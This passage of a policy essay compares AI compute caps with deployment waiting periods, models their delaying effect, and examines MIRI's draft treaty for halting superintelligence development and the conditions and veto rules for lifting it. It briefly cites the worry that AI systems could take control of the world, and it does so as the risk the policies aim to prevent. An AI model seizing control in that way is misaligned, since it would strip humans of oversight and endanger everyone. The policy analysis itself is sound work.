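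On this forecast, Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining by six weeks causes a delay of only two or three days, a shorter delay than the 14-day wait produces, because staff can keep improving their methods in the meantime and then start a better training run. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay, but even if the true figure were a week, most of the lost time would have been made up elsewhere. A drafter who judged the two restrictions by length alone would rank them in the wrong order, a mistake that a forecasting model can help to prevent.

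Exact dates deserve much less trust. Larsen and Dean call their one-year figure a rough estimate and aren't very confident in any detail of the proposal. A simple formula for research progress offers a check on it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses one in which the pace depends on research labour, human or AI, and on the compute available for experiments:

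Pace of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If the cap cut research compute from 64% to 15% of the total and labour stayed the same, progress would slow to about 52% of its former pace. But AI systems doing research also run on that compute. If they supplied all the labour and it fell in proportion, progress would slow to about 23%. In these two cases, something that was a year away would take between two and four years. A one-year delay is therefore plausible, particularly since the company would keep buying chips.

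Estimates of how much AI speeds up research depend heavily on their assumptions. METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that the share is less than half once we account for a company giving more compute to researchers who become more productive. If so, restricting compute would do more than METR's figure suggests, and keeping new models out of research would do less. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), two of the AI Futures forecasters, posting as elifland and romeo, rate caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally use both. They expect the cap to slow progress at once and the waiting period to help more in the long run.

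None of these forecasts includes an estimate of how much a delay would reduce the risk. If the risk started at 20% and research cut it by a tenth each year, it would fall to 18% after a year and about 19.7% after two months, and would hardly change after three days. At that rate, no single limit in the table would help much unless people used the time for something besides ordinary safety research. Larsen and Dean also think a year is probably too short to prevent AI systems from taking control, and they want governments to use it to agree on a more durable policy.

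### Conditions for lifting an international ban

The durable policy several of these writers have in mind is an international halt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty for one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs need no approval.

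Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it, so they limit compute instead. They also point out that arms-control treaties often use numbers because states can interpret words differently. A 1974 treaty, for example, capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

Fixed compute thresholds need regular updating, though. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce what takes 10²⁶ today. The draft therefore also restricts research on algorithms and lets a technical body propose new thresholds.

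For ending the halt, Scher and colleagues switch from numbers to words. They suggest that the conditions might include:

- an alignment research field with a record, over years, of solving the relevant problems;
- an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology;
- a single, globally monitored development project that proceeds with "due caution".

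Leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues leave the details open and think the halt could last for decades.

The much shorter Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025, calls for a prohibition that would end only once there was a "broad scientific consensus" that developers would build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supported going ahead. The Statement and MIRI's conditions both depend on scientific consensus, but MIRI's also require a record of success, which is harder to produce by persuasion. Only the Statement makes public support a separate condition. Public support matters for legitimacy, and a poll could measure it, but it is weak evidence that a system is safe.

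Drafters could make "consensus" more like a rule by naming the experts, the question and the share who must agree. They would have to choose the experts before anyone knew how the candidates would vote, or each side would try to pack the list. Even a clear majority could be wrong, given how little experienced researchers agreed in the *TASTE* experiment before they talked with one another.

MIRI's proposed voting rules may matter more than the wording. The United States and China would initially be the only members of the council that governs the agreement, and any decision would need both to agree. If each country independently approved 5% of unsafe restarts and rejected 20% of safe ones, together they would approve only 0.25% of unsafe restarts but reject 36% of safe ones. That bias is sensible given that an unsafe restart is so much worse than an unnecessary extension of the pause.

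The same veto reduces safety when a limit needs tightening. The head of the technical body could lower a compute threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. Either government could therefore restore the looser limit by withholding approval. A draft that guarded more against overly loose limits than overly strict ones would keep an emergency reduction in force until both countries agreed to reverse it.

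### Leicht's doubts about pauses and existing mechanisms

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks that halting AI progress and then resuming it from a worse position would be a blunder. A country that stopped might lose ground and gain little. But Leicht expects governments to try to slow AI down before long, and would like them to be able to do so.

How bad the new position would be depends on what a country loses while it waits. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States' main advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, and that a few months' lead in research matters less. A pause would use up the research lead, but the United States would keep its chips. If Parrack is right, a false hold would harm the United States less than people usually assume, provided that export controls continue to keep advanced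 chips from China.

Leicht also considers most of the available tools almost unworkable today. Limits on inputs such as compute are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but they seem fairly easy to game. He would combine them, in sequence, with safety standards that developers must meet and direct limits on how much progress developers may make at a time. None of these is ready for use, and a legislature that starts from nothing may take longer to pass a bill than companies take to produce a new generation of models.

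Leicht expects politicians to choose a blunt method, such as shutting down one or two laboratories or banning new models, if no better one exists when they become alarmed. A halt ordered that way would probably begin without a test for ending it, as both American pauses on gain-of-function research did.
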